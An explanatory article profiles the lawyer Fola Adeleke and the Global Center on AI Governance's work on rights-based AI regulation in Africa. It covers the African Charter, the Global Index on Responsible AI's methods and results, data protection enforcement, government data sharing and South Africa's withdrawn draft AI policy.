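# Fola Adeleke on AI governance and human rights in Africa

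## Who is Fola Adeleke, and what does a rights-based approach to AI mean?

Fola Adeleke is a privacy and human rights lawyer who works on AI governance, the laws, institutions and policies that societies use to control AI, especially in Africa. He is executive director of the Global Center on AI Governance (the center), a research and policy organisation rooted in South Africa that he founded in early 2024 with Rachel Adams, its chief executive. Much of his work on AI is joint, and some is published only under the center's name. This work builds on the legal idea that an AI system that affects people also affects rights they already have in law, so someone owes them a duty, and they need a way to seek redress when that duty isn't met.

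### From investment treaties to AI

Adeleke came to AI from foreign investment law. He earned a doctorate in international economic law at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, was a Fulbright scholar at Columbia University's center on sustainable investment, and supervised projects on business and human rights at Harvard Law School. He then headed research at the South African Human Rights Commission, where he led the monitoring of South Africa's human rights obligations for United Nations bodies. *Fola Adeleke*, a profile by Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, gives these details. He joined the 2017–18 cohort of that fellowship programme, which is at the London School of Economics.

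His current university posts are less clear. The fellowship profile lists him as a visiting associate professor at Witwatersrand's law school. MDR Strategy's *Dr. Fola Adeleke*, a biography for a conference in Toronto in February 2026, omits the word "visiting" and adds an assistant professorship in commercial law at Saint Mary's University in Canada. The two accounts are consistent if the Witwatersrand post is a visiting one, since Adeleke lives in Canada, belongs to the Nova Scotia bar and sits on that province's human rights commission.

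He leads the center's African Observatory on Responsible AI, a programme of research, training and policy advice. AI4D's *Fola Adeleke* lists him as the Observatory's principal investigator. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), in its first year the Observatory ran a one-week course on AI and human rights with the University of Pretoria for 50 people from 20 African countries, including data protection commissioners. UNESCO also appointed the Observatory to assess how ready nine countries in southern and eastern Africa were for ethical AI. The center's other large project is an index of what governments do to protect rights from AI.

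Adeleke's book *International Investment Law and Policy in Africa* (Routledge, 2018) explores a human rights-based approach to regulating investment and settling investment disputes. It addresses an imbalance in investment treaties, which commonly let a foreign company take a state to international arbitration when a new law lowers the value of its investment. People who live beside the company's mine usually have no such route, and older treaties put few duties on the investor. A government that tightens its water rules after a spill may therefore face a claim for damages from the company responsible. A human rights-based approach recognises that the neighbours have claims of their own. The state must still protect them, whatever it has promised investors, and both the state and arbitrators should take that duty into account, the state when it writes its investment law and arbitrators when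 they judge a dispute.

In a statement on the fellowship's site, Adeleke goes further and argues that corporations can no longer stop at avoiding harm, but have a "positive obligation to protect people, communities and the environment". This is a broader duty than the one in the usual international standard, the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, companies should respect rights, which means not infringing them and dealing with harms in which they are involved, while states are responsible for protection. Adeleke's version is attractive where the state is weak, but vague. A company with a duty to protect needs to know whom it must protect, against what, and at whose cost. A government may also be glad to leave the job to the company.

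Adeleke's examples in that statement are tax evasion and profit shifting, and he does not mention AI. Applying the argument to AI companies is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a foreign AI supplier, like a foreign mining company, can be richer and better advised than the state that has to regulate it. One difference is that a mine has a site and a licence that a government can revoke, whereas an AI company may serve millions of users in a country where it has no office. If anything, that makes a direct duty on the company more important.

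### A refused loan, step by step

In its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the Global Center on AI Governance contrasts its human rights-based research with the "efficiency-driven paradigms" that it says dominate discussion of AI. The rights-based method is older than AI and belongs to human rights law in general. It involves identifying which right is at stake, who bears the duty, what the duty requires and what remedy the affected person has.

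Suppose a market trader in Durban applies for a loan on her phone. A model scores her based on her payment records, and the lender turns her down within seconds.

A rights-based approach starts with her rights. South Africa's constitution protects equality and privacy, and Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act restricts significant decisions based solely on an automated profile, including a profile of someone's creditworthiness. The lender, which made the decision, and the state both have duties toward her. The state must maintain laws and a regulator that keep lenders from discriminating. The firm that built the model may also have duties toward her, but the law applies to it less directly.

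Section 71 lets the lender automate decisions about contracts, but when it refuses an applicant, it must let her make representations and give her enough information about the logic behind the score to do so. She can complain to the Information Regulator, which enforces the act, or go to court. A useful outcome would be a new decision by a person and, if the model was faulty, a correction that also helps the next applicant. If a government agency had stopped her child grant instead, the state would have made the decision, and she could also invoke her constitutional rights to social security and fair administrative action.

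Voluntary ethics principles would give her much less. The lender might publish a promise of fairness, but she could not normally sue to enforce it, and the lender would decide what fairness meant. Leah Junck, the center's head of research, observes in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* (2026) that private companies in Africa already define fairness largely on their own terms.

Risk-based regulation starts from the AI system instead of the person affected. The European Union's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so suppliers of such systems must manage their risks, document them and make human oversight possible. Unlike the trader's complaint, these rules are meant to work before anyone is harmed, and they cover people who never complain. But legislators have to classify the systems correctly in advance. In practice the approaches mix, and the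 EU's act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. UNESCO lists the rights-based, risk-based and principles-based approaches among nine that governments use.

### What the African Charter adds

The trader's complaint concerns one decision about one person, but some harms affect whole groups, and no single applicant could prove them from her own file. A model trained on foreign borrowers may misjudge everyone who speaks a certain language, or a foreign company may collect a whole country's payment data and keep the profit.

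The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, offers a way to frame such cases. Its Articles 19 to 24 give rights to peoples as well as individuals: equality and freedom from domination by another people, self-determination, control over natural wealth, development, peace and a satisfactory environment. A claim under these articles can address the whole pattern, including who controls the data and who gains from it. At least one such claim has succeeded outside technology. In 2010 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (the African Commission), which monitors compliance with the Charter, found that Kenya had violated the right to development of the Endorois, a community it had evicted from their land around Lake Bogoria in the 1970s.

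Article 21 of the Charter obliges states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, "particularly that practised by international monopolies". Commissioner Solomon Ayele Dersso applied it to the cobalt, lithium and rare earths used in military AI in a paper for the United Nations, *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025). This is close to Adeleke's earlier subject of investors and host states. However, the Charter never defines a "people", so a court would first have to decide whether a group such as the speakers of a badly served language is one.

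The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has tried to work out what the Charter means for AI. It called for a study in February 2021, and drafting followed an inception workshop that Biometric Update dates to 2023. Dersso's *Inter-Session Activity Report* (2024) records that, after a first expert review, a wider meeting in Kigali went through the draft in the autumn of 2024. The Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, which gave technical support, then invited comments on the Commission's behalf until 8 May 2025, and ICNL (2025) sent some jointly with African digital rights groups. The study appears to have stalled there. None of the Commission's seven communiqués from the *Final Communiqué of the 83rd Ordinary Session* (2025) to the *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session* (2026) lists it among adopted documents. At the 88th session, which closed in July 2026,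 the Commission did review draft guidelines on the responsibilities of technology companies.

The African Commission's draft *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) mainly argues that large technology companies, most of them foreign, now hold a good deal of the power over people's lives that states once held. Human rights law puts its main duties on states because they had the most power. The Commission concludes that a state has to consider how it regulates and oversees these companies as well as what it does itself. It finds a "huge regulatory gap" on the continent and asks governments for laws that include transparency, accountability and redress.

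Its chapters on specific rights are more concrete. On health, the Commission notes that a patient can hold a human surgeon accountable for an error, but that it is hard to assign responsibility when a surgical robot makes one. On education, it reports that some AI tutors have discouraged girls from studying science, and that the people it consulted wanted money spent on equipping human teachers before it was spent on machines.

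The Charter gives individuals duties toward their families and communities, and the Commission leaves open whether these could extend to corporations. The question bears directly on Adeleke's claim about companies, because a positive obligation to protect has little basis in African treaty law at present and would have more if corporations had these duties.

The public record shows a smaller role for Adeleke in the study than the one in MDR Strategy's biography, which credits his advisory work with shaping it. Dersso, who led the study with Commissioner Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, names Thompson Chengeta, a law professor, as the consultant who gave technical assistance. The draft cites Adeleke twice, once for a paper written with F. Akinwale and once for a paper of his own, both times to support passages on the benefits of AI in government and in reducing poverty. The argument about state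 duties is the Commission's, though Adeleke may well have given advice in meetings that the draft doesn't mention.

Participants in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Pretoria Consultations* disagreed on the related question of whether AI calls for new rights at all. Some held that existing treaties already cover matters such as algorithmic transparency, while others wanted formal recognition of new rights suited to African conditions. Adeleke moderated the closing panel on an AI bill of human rights, but that role doesn't indicate which side he takes.

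### Tech justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa

The Global Center on AI Governance's fullest account of how rights fare in practice is *Advancing Tech Justice in Africa*, launched in March 2026 with the Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria. Junck credits it to the two organisations' research teams and names no individual authors. The center does not list Adeleke among the speakers at the launch, so the findings are best read as the center's rather than his.

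Khusoko (2026), an African business outlet, summarised the argument as saying that Africa lacks power rather than laws. People elsewhere own the infrastructure and capital behind the systems Africans use, and they write the rules. The country cases support this in different ways. In Nigeria, opaque algorithms set ride-hailing drivers' pay and decide who gets work. Kenyans used social media to organise against the killing of women and against the 2024 finance bill, but the same tools exposed women to online abuse and activists to surveillance. South Africa has some of the continent's strongest norms on responsible AI, but because of language barriers and inequality, many people there still experience the digital economy as something that takes from them. Junck does see hope in the finding that technology ventures led by South Africans give workers the most protection.

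### Rights where courts are weak

One objection is that adding rights to the list may achieve very little if people still go unprotected despite existing laws.

The African Commission's own figures support the objection. Under the Charter, states must report every two years on how they apply it. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) reports that, of 54 states, seven were up to date in May 2026, 18 had more than three reports overdue and six had never filed one. The national human rights bodies that should monitor states at home do little better. The Commission's *Final communiqué of the 85th ordinary session* (2025) reports that 30 of its 38 affiliated bodies were behind with their own reports. The Commission also decides few complaints on their merits. Its *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026) and the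 two later communiqués together record only 12 such decisions for the whole continent in the first seven months of 2026, and 22 complaints struck out. Even when complainants win, the state may not comply. A decade after the Endorois ruling, Kenya had not given the land back.

National courts are the more realistic route, but Junck describes them as often underfunded or lacking independence, with justice coming long after the harm. A case the Commission mentions in its study illustrates this delay. An Ethiopian professor was killed in 2021, during the Tigray war, after Facebook posts incited violence against him. His son sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya in 2022, and in April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear the case.

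The objection is weaker than it seems. The son could sue because Kenyan law gave him a right to invoke in court, which an ethics statement would not have done. The center also finds that strategic litigation, meaning cases brought to change the law for many people, is growing. Weak institutions are no reason to prefer the alternatives. Risk-based regulation needs officials who can inspect a model before it goes on sale, which is probably harder for a poor state than hearing a complaint. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief on the harm done by weak institutions in Kenya and Ethiopia, recommends national bodies to oversee AI, which any of these approaches would need.

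The objection is strongest against a rights-based approach that waits for victims to come forward. The trader in Durban may never learn that a model was used to refuse her, and if she does, she may not have the money or time for a complaint that takes months. Junck proposes acting earlier, particularly in labour and health, by involving the people a system will affect in decisions about its design. She also proposes paying for lawyers for claimants who have none.

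## How does the Global Index on Responsible AI measure what countries do?

The Global Index on Responsible AI gives each country a score out of 100 for what it does to protect people's rights from AI. The center has published two editions, in June 2024 and July 2026. For each edition, local researchers searched for laws, strategies, government programmes and civil society projects, and the center's team turned their findings into scores. A high score means that a government has written rules and begun to act on them, but it doesn't show that people are safer.

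### Rights instead of readiness

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine AI indexes, including the center's. Most of the older ones measure how well placed a country is to build or use AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the methodology paper for the second edition, cites the media company Tortoise's index of national AI capacity, the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of governments' readiness to use AI, and the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI. A country could do well on all three while giving people no way to challenge an automated decision.

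The Global Center on AI Governance also wanted to hold governments to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted in 2021. In *Why is global measurement important?*, the center argues that measurement shows which states are acting on the recommendation and which need help.

Adams published a design for the index in 2022, before the center existed. The two reports and the 2026 methodology have seven authors each. Adams is listed first and Adeleke second on both reports, and Adeleke is listed first on the methodology.

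### The 2024 edition

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) covers 138 countries, 41 of them African, from November 2021 to November 2023. One researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions, 98 for each of 19 thematic areas such as gender equality or public procurement. These areas fall into three dimensions: human rights, governance and capacities. In every area the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, or "pillars": government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), government actions, and work by universities, companies and civil society. Regional partners checked the answers. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes how that think tank supervised researchers in 15 countries and approved or rejected their questionnaires before further review.

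Frameworks and actions each made up 40% of the score, and work outside government made up 20%. *Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025), an outside analysis of the 2024 data, explains that the center's team also multiplied each country's results by coefficients for factors such as the rule of law, corruption and civil freedoms. The lowest possible coefficient was 0.25, so a government with very weak institutions could keep as little as a quarter of its marks for an AI policy.

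Most countries scored poorly, with two-thirds at 25 or less. Africa had the lowest regional average, 5.83, and the Netherlands came first with 86.16. Adams and colleagues found that 39% of countries had a national AI strategy, but that most of these were hard to enforce. Only 35 countries had a framework that provided redress for harm from AI, and only 24 had a framework on gender. Of 33 frameworks on labour protection, seven were enforceable laws. Countries scored highest on international cooperation, largely because governments could cite their adoption of the UNESCO recommendation.

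These findings explain why the center distrusts readiness as a measure. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) treated new strategies in poorer countries as a possible sign of progress. The center found that the 34 countries scoring between 25 and 50 in its own data were still far from being able to ensure responsible AI, even though 79% of them already had a strategy.

According to EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, the index's first edition informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia, though EWMI is a partner in the project and so not a neutral source.

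### What changed in 2026

The Global Center on AI Governance had intended to publish the index every year, with a second edition in early 2025. It later planned to launch that edition in July 2026 alongside the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Financial Nigeria reports that the release took place in Cape Town on 8 July. The edition covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, from November 2023 to September 2025. In its annual report, written before the launch, the center reported more than 150 researchers and more than 100,000 data points. The methodology lists more than 160 researchers, reviewers and other contributors, but only 68,138 data points. The lower figure is safer because it comes with the finished dataset.

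The new framework has 38 indicators. The team sorts 37 of them by subject and by type of evidence. There are five subjects, called dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and governments' own use of AI. There are three types of evidence, called pillars, and every dimension draws on all three.

| Pillar | Evidence | Indicators | Weight |
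|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Government frameworks and programmes | 17 | 60% |
| Civil society engagement | Civil society projects, and official channels for consulting civil society | 5 | 10% |
| Enabling conditions | Existing international data, for example on the rule of law and cybersecurity | 15 | 30% |

The last indicator records whether a government has used AI in ways the authors consider unacceptable, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. Any such use lowers the country's final score.

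The index no longer counts what universities and companies do, partly because the team wanted to lighten the researchers' work. It also lacks a promised thematic area on disability. It now covers disability rights only as one of the topics that a civil society project can address.

Researchers must support every answer with a public source, in any language. A coordinator or regional supervisor checks the submission, a global reviewer checks it again, and a central team then looks for inconsistencies between countries. Governments have no say in whether the index covers them.

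### From a law to a score

For each of the 17 policy topics, a country can earn 16 points for its frameworks and six for its programmes. Suppose a country passes a binding law on redress for harm from AI, which was the Durban trader's problem. The law gets 12 points for its type, one for applying across sectors and one because the government consulted the people concerned. It names a body to implement it but arranges no monitoring, which earns half a point, and it covers half of what the researchers look for, which earns another half. Two government programmes add two points each to the law's 15, for a total of 19 out of 22, or 86 on a scale of 0 to 100. A guideline with the same scope and coverage, and no programmes, would get 8.5 points, or 39.

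A framework loses a tenth of its points if it exempts defence and security. It usually loses half if it is the country's only framework on a topic and binds only the state or only private actors.

The team averages the indicators within each pillar and dimension, and then calculates:

Dimension score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions

Final score = average of the five dimension scores × misuse multiplier

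The multiplier is 1 for a country with no documented misuse, 0.96 for one case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

This last step may have lowered Kenya's rank. Kenya's published score is 39.53, and the center reports documented misuse there. If researchers found one case, Kenya had 39.53 ÷ 0.96 = 41.18 points before the penalty. If they found two, it had 39.53 ÷ 0.93 = 42.51. Egypt, one place above Kenya in Africa, has 41.26. The penalty would therefore have moved Kenya from second place to third if researchers found two cases, but not if they found one.

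### The 2026 results

The average country scored about 35 on the index. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, found evidence that active frameworks were being implemented in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. The launch statement, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, adds that 58% of countries have a framework on AI transparency, but only 18% require disclosure of the systems government uses. Frameworks on retraining workers exist in 72 countries, and frameworks on protecting them exist in 39. Researchers found credible evidence of government misuse in 35 countries.

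Norway came first with 74.66, and eight of the top ten countries belong to the European Union. The method helps those eight because the Global Index on Responsible AI counts the EU's AI Act as equivalent to a national framework in each member state. In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation notes that the act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since 2024.

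Africa again had the lowest regional average, 22. Only six of its 39 countries scored above the world average: Morocco and the five in the table below. The last column gives the range of ranks Adeleke and colleagues got when they varied their method.

| Country | Score | World rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 45.93 | 38 | 36–46 |
| Egypt | 41.26 | 48 | 39–48 |
| Kenya | 39.53 | 50 | 50–59 |
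| Ghana | 38.43 | 56 | 54–62 |
| Benin | 37.01 | 59 | 53–62 |

The researchers documented 170 cases in which an African framework covered one of the policy topics, and 21% of these were legally enforceable. African governments had put 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills into practice, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Governments presumably find it easier and less awkward to start training programmes than to oversee their own systems.

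allAfrica (2026) reports that Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's technology minister, credited deliberate government effort for a rise of 42 places. The method doesn't support that reading. The formula, the indicators and the set of countries all changed, and Adeleke and colleagues rule out comparing overall scores between editions. Africa's two averages can't be compared either. This is awkward for the funders, since AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* gives tracking gaps over time as an aim of the second edition.

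Similar evidence from the two editions can be compared on 14 indicators, such as whether a framework exists and whether it is binding. By this comparison, the average country in the Global South had frameworks on 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second, though 78% of cases there are still non-binding.

### Points for paper

Countries earn more points for having documents than for making them enforceable. Laws, policies and strategies all start with 10 to 12 points, so replacing a non-binding strategy with a binding law adds at most two points out of 22 for the type of document. A government would earn at least 27 points out of 100, without running any programmes, if it had a single non-binding strategy that touched all 17 topics, applied to both the state and companies, and exempted no one. The average African country's total score is lower than that. Making the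 strategy binding would add fewer than three points, and replacing it with an equally broad binding law would add between five and six.

Programmes can add more points, but the team counts them without considering their scale, so a small pilot project and a well-staffed inspectorate would each add two points.

The 2024 formula was stricter in one respect, because it reduced the marks for a policy where institutions were weak. The 2026 formula instead adds institutions as a separate pillar, so a strategy in a country without working courts now earns as many marks as the same strategy in Norway. Adeleke and colleagues made this change to make scores easier to interpret, and it does, but a policy's marks no longer reflect the state's ability to carry it out.

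Their general reply is that the index records the existence and characteristics of governance measures and does not directly assess whether they work. They also ask readers to look at the evidence behind the scores. This is a fair answer for researchers, who can use the separate figures on implementation and binding force, but a less satisfactory one for the ranking, which is the part ministers quote.

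### States with few records

Kumar and colleagues warn that relying on public data could make the results reflect government transparency more than how well responsible AI practices work. Adeleke and colleagues accept that differences in publication and access to information may affect scores. A ministry that runs a good programme but never puts it online gets no credit for it. Local researchers who read the national languages reduce this problem, but they can't find unpublished information.

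When the Index measures misuse, the bias instead favours secretive governments. Researchers can record a surveillance system only if a journalist, court or campaigner has exposed it, and the authors concede that such evidence is scarcer where civil society is weak. The launch statement names Kenya, Ghana and Uganda as African countries with documented cases, but governments elsewhere on the continent may not behave better.

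The 2026 edition leaves out 15 African states. The center chose countries partly by whether it could find a suitable researcher. In 2026, Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* announced a rival index that covers all 54 African states.

### How much the weights matter

The center set the weights using its own judgement. For the first edition, members of the core team each divided 100 points among the pillars, and the 2026 weights follow the same logic. Adeleke and colleagues say they give civil society 10% because its influence on policy is indirect and the data are patchy, and that better data would let them raise the weight.

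Equal weighting at the lower levels produces some odd results. Each dimension makes up a fifth of the score, and the policy pillar makes up 60% of each dimension. In trust and safety, four topics share that 60% equally, so redress, one of the four, is worth 3% of the total. A country's share of low-carbon electricity, one of two enabling conditions under ethics and sustainability, is also worth 3%. Giving these two the same weight is hard to defend in an index built on human rights, where a remedy is essential. The team also found that leaving out the electricity figure changes the ranking more than leaving out any other indicator.

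To test the ranking, the team recalculated it with five ways of scaling the data and three sets of weights, and dropped each country's best and worst result. Norway always stayed first. In a wider set of tests using these scaling methods, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. The published method is nearly the least favourable to South Africa, which ranks 77th in a range from 48 to 79. It is much more favourable to China, which ranks 42nd in a range from 40 to 72. This is probably because China has more official policy, while South Africa has more civil society activity and stronger legal institutions, which count for less. Nigeria's lead in Africa is fairly solid, although its range overlaps with Egypt's.

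The authors conclude that the index is reliable and that its sensitivity to weights should not count as a weakness. They describe the statistical check behind this as independent, but Daniela Benavente, who is thanked in the 2026 report for the statistical review, is also a co-author of the methodology. A review by someone outside the project would be more convincing.

### Saudi Arabia in two rankings

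Saudi Arabia ranks 67th in the Global Index on Responsible AI, and 67th or lower in every published variation of it. But it ranks first in the Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Saudi Arabia Ranks First Globally in Public Sector AI Adoption*. France and Germany, fourth and sixth in the Global Index, are "cautious adopters" in the adoption index.

Castro (2026) explains in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* that the adoption index is based on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, with sponsorship from Google. "First globally" therefore means first among those ten countries. The index measures how well AI works for the officials who use it, whereas the center looks for rules that protect the people those officials serve. An official may be happy with a system that denies someone a benefit and gives them no way to appeal.

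The same distinction applies to Nigeria's 2026 results. Whitehead (2026) pointed out in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* that leading on governance is not the same as deploying AI.

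## What would African states need in order to regulate AI?

Most African states already have a data protection law, which controls how companies and public bodies use information about people and so covers many uses of AI. They more often lack a regulator with the staff, technical skill and independence to apply that law, and rules for the harms it doesn't cover. Adeleke and the center have worked on both problems, writing training material for regulators and studying how governments share data with AI developers. They also plan to examine whether Kenya could enforce a dedicated AI law.

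### 44 laws and 37 working authorities

In April 2026, 44 African countries had data protection laws and 37 had a working data protection authority, according to *Data Governance Across Africa*, a map by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) cites slightly higher figures, 45 and 39, from the payments company Yellow Card. Recent additions include Djibouti, the Gambia and Burundi, which passed laws between June 2025 and January 2026, according to Techeconomy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws*.

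Governments can also abolish these authorities. Tech Hive Advisory's 2026 *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports that Niger's government dissolved its authority and divided the work between the justice and interior ministries. An interior ministry is badly placed to investigate how its own police use facial recognition.

Some data protection authorities exist in law but barely function. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* notes that Lesotho passed its data protection law in 2011 and still had no commission more than a decade later. Even South Africa's Information Regulator, which is among the continent's best-resourced authorities, has reported severe capacity constraints.

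Still, enforcement is growing. In July 2025 Uganda won its first criminal conviction under its data law, sending a director of a digital lender to prison for using personal data without consent. Tech Hive Advisory lists a $505,000 fine for a technology company in Angola and a Kenyan judgment ordering the phone company Safaricom to pay 11 subscribers 9.9 million shillings for violating their privacy. The most relevant case here is also from Kenya, where the High Court suspended an AI-assisted service for reading medical scans over alleged breaches of health and data protection law, without needing an AI act.

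### What "solely automated" leaves out

The Durban trader's main protection, Section 71 of South Africa's data protection act, covers only decisions based "solely" on an automated profile, which leaves a large gap. If an employee glances at the score and clicks "decline", the lender can argue that a person decided, and the section doesn't specify how much that person has to know or do. According to Broadcast Media Africa, Alison Tilley, a member of the Information Regulator, has acknowledged that requiring human intervention is not enough on its own.

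Section 71 also does not expressly require the company to tell the trader that a model made the decision. Kenya's Data Protection Act is better because Section 35 requires the company to notify her in writing and lets her ask for a new decision. Few South Africans are likely to realize without being told that a model was involved. The center contributed questions to a national survey of 3,095 people, and the Global Center on AI Governance reports that around two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited understanding of what "AI" means.

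Some harms don't involve a decision about a particular person. A chatbot may give the trader dangerous medical advice, or a model may work badly in her language. The act still governs any personal data in such systems, but it doesn't require developers to test whether a model is safe. Msibi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability and Data Protection in South Africa*, calls the law on accountability for AI harms "profoundly underdeveloped". That is fair for the chatbot but too harsh for credit scoring, where the trader has a usable claim.

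### Training the regulator

The Global Center on AI Governance published its *Training Playbook for Data Protection Authorities* on 18 July 2025, according to the center's *Research Repository*. Selamawit Engida Abdella, Adeleke, Ayantola Alayande and others wrote it as a pilot for South Africa's Information Regulator. Google commissioned it as part of a larger set of projects on African regulation.

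The center describes the training as covering four subjects: AI accountability, impact assessments, monitoring and evaluation, and dispute resolution. These correspond fairly well to the stages of a regulator's work. With the Durban lender, an official might use them like this:

1. **Accountability.** The official establishes who chose the model, who built it, who supplied the data and who can change it.
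2. **Impact assessment.** The official asks for the lender's written analysis of whom the model could harm, and checks whether the lender tested it on people like market traders, who have irregular incomes.
3. **Monitoring.** After launch, the official compares refusal rates across districts or language groups, because a model that passed its first test may do worse as borrowers change.
4. **Dispute resolution.** When the trader complains, the official tries to settle the matter or moves to formal enforcement.

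The second and third steps are the most valuable, because the regulator can take them before anyone complains. They also need the most technical skill. Mukelani Dimba, an acting executive at the Information Regulator, argues in an interview that governing data rights takes both legal and technical expertise (Ndlovu, 2026, *Popia is strong, Paia needs reform, says Information Regulator*).

There is little evidence on whether the training worked. The center's annual report has a photograph of its researcher Mark Gaffley opening a session for the regulator in Johannesburg, but its account of the project includes no results or number of officials trained. In May or June 2026 the regulator issued an enforcement notice against a Johannesburg college that had disclosed its employees' personal data, but the case did not involve AI. A better test would be whether the regulator has opened its own AI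 inquiries since the training.

Even excellent training wouldn't create new posts, so small authorities might do better to share a few engineers. They could arrange this through the Network of African Data Protection Authorities, which adopted a plan for coordinated work from 2026 to 2030 at its meeting in Abidjan.

### When the state supplies the data

A government that regulates AI may also supply data to its developers, who want the health records, school registers and benefit lists it holds. In *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) give Zimbabwe as a warning. In 2018 the facial recognition company CloudWalk made a deal to provide a digital identity system before the country's elections, and obtained a national database of Zimbabwean faces. At the time,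 Zimbabwe had no personal data law to protect the people in it.

The report compares four ways for a government to share data.

| Model | How it works | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | Anyone can download and reuse the data | Equal access at low cost | Unsuitable for personal data, and large companies may benefit most |
| Contract | The state sets terms for a particular recipient | Can set precise limits on use, storage and disclosure | The public may never see the terms |
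| Data stewardship | A trusted body manages access, or helps people share their own data | People keep more control | May yield too little data to train AI |
| Public-private partnership | The state and companies pool data or infrastructure for a service | Allows sharing in bulk | Partners may gain an unfair advantage over rivals |

Britain's health service used a contract to give Google's AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for a kidney app, but the parties didn't follow the safeguards in force. Under Taiwan's stewardship model, the health insurer lets people send their own records to approved apps, but of more than 10 million users in 2022, only about 30,000 had done so. Colombia avoided most of the privacy problem by sharing weather and crop data, and rice farmers who followed the resulting forecasts in 2014 avoided losses of about $3.6 million. Adams and colleagues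 sensibly suggest that cautious governments start with data that isn't about people.

In January 2021, Nigeria's government launched the Rapid Response Register, with World Bank funding, to send money to poor city dwellers during the pandemic. Officials needed another way to find these people because the last census was from 2006.

1. A machine-learning model compared satellite images with household surveys and learned which visible features, such as road quality and building density, went with poverty. Officials selected 1,163 of the poorest wards, with about 20 million people.
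2. The government gave its existing register of poor households to a private AI developer and to phone companies.
3. It used bank customers' biometric identity numbers to find those with an average balance below 5,000 naira.
4. These people received automated messages, confirmed their identity by phone and then got payments for six months.

The original design included visits by survey officials and checks against charities' lists, but the government automated the process instead. The automated process could miss poor people who lived in the wrong ward or had no phone, and in several cases those without a bank account. Others ignored the messages because they suspected fraud.

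A right against automated decisions would have done little for many of them. A woman in the wrong ward never applied, so she had no refusal to contest. She needed a local office that could add her to the list.

The people on the register had weak protection too. Nigeria had no data protection act until June 2023, and the government used a health-emergency exception in its guidelines to process people's data without consent. Adams and colleagues found no sign of a data-sharing agreement with the AI developer, although other public agencies had to sign one to use the register. The researchers also couldn't get a clear answer about which datasets the government had used.

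They nevertheless call the programme an effective way to reach millions of people quickly. This claim is hard to check because they don't report how many poor people got the money or how many missed out.

The report ends with eight principles. Four concern when to share data: for public benefit, with accountability for the AI system, with participation by the people the data describes, and in a way that is fair to them. The other four concern how to share it: transparently, securely, in the smallest necessary amount, and with respect for privacy and other rights. The Nigerian register had a public benefit but did badly on participation and transparency. The principles don't establish which should take priority when they conflict, such as when home visits would make a list fairer but delay emergency payments.

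### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and announced its withdrawal 16 days later. The news site News24 had found that the draft cited academic journals that didn't exist, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the finding and said the citations had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility". South Africa formally withdrew the draft on 12 June.

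The government then appointed an independent panel to write a new draft. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the public won't see the draft until the Cabinet approves it for comment, which is not due before March 2027. In November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to discuss the redraft. Whitehead (2026) adds in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that members are considering a separate AI act.

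The center's part in this is unclear. In the Global Center on AI Governance's latest annual report, Adeleke writes that the center will "keep working closely" with the government on its national AI strategy and will hold events with Google on the priorities for the AI policy. He doesn't say what the center has advised, or whether it commented on the withdrawn draft. South Africa's science department helps fund the center, but the draft came from the communications department. An advisory role wouldn't show that the center was responsible for the false references, and Malatsi attributed the failure to the government in the quote that gives Whitehead (2026) its title, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

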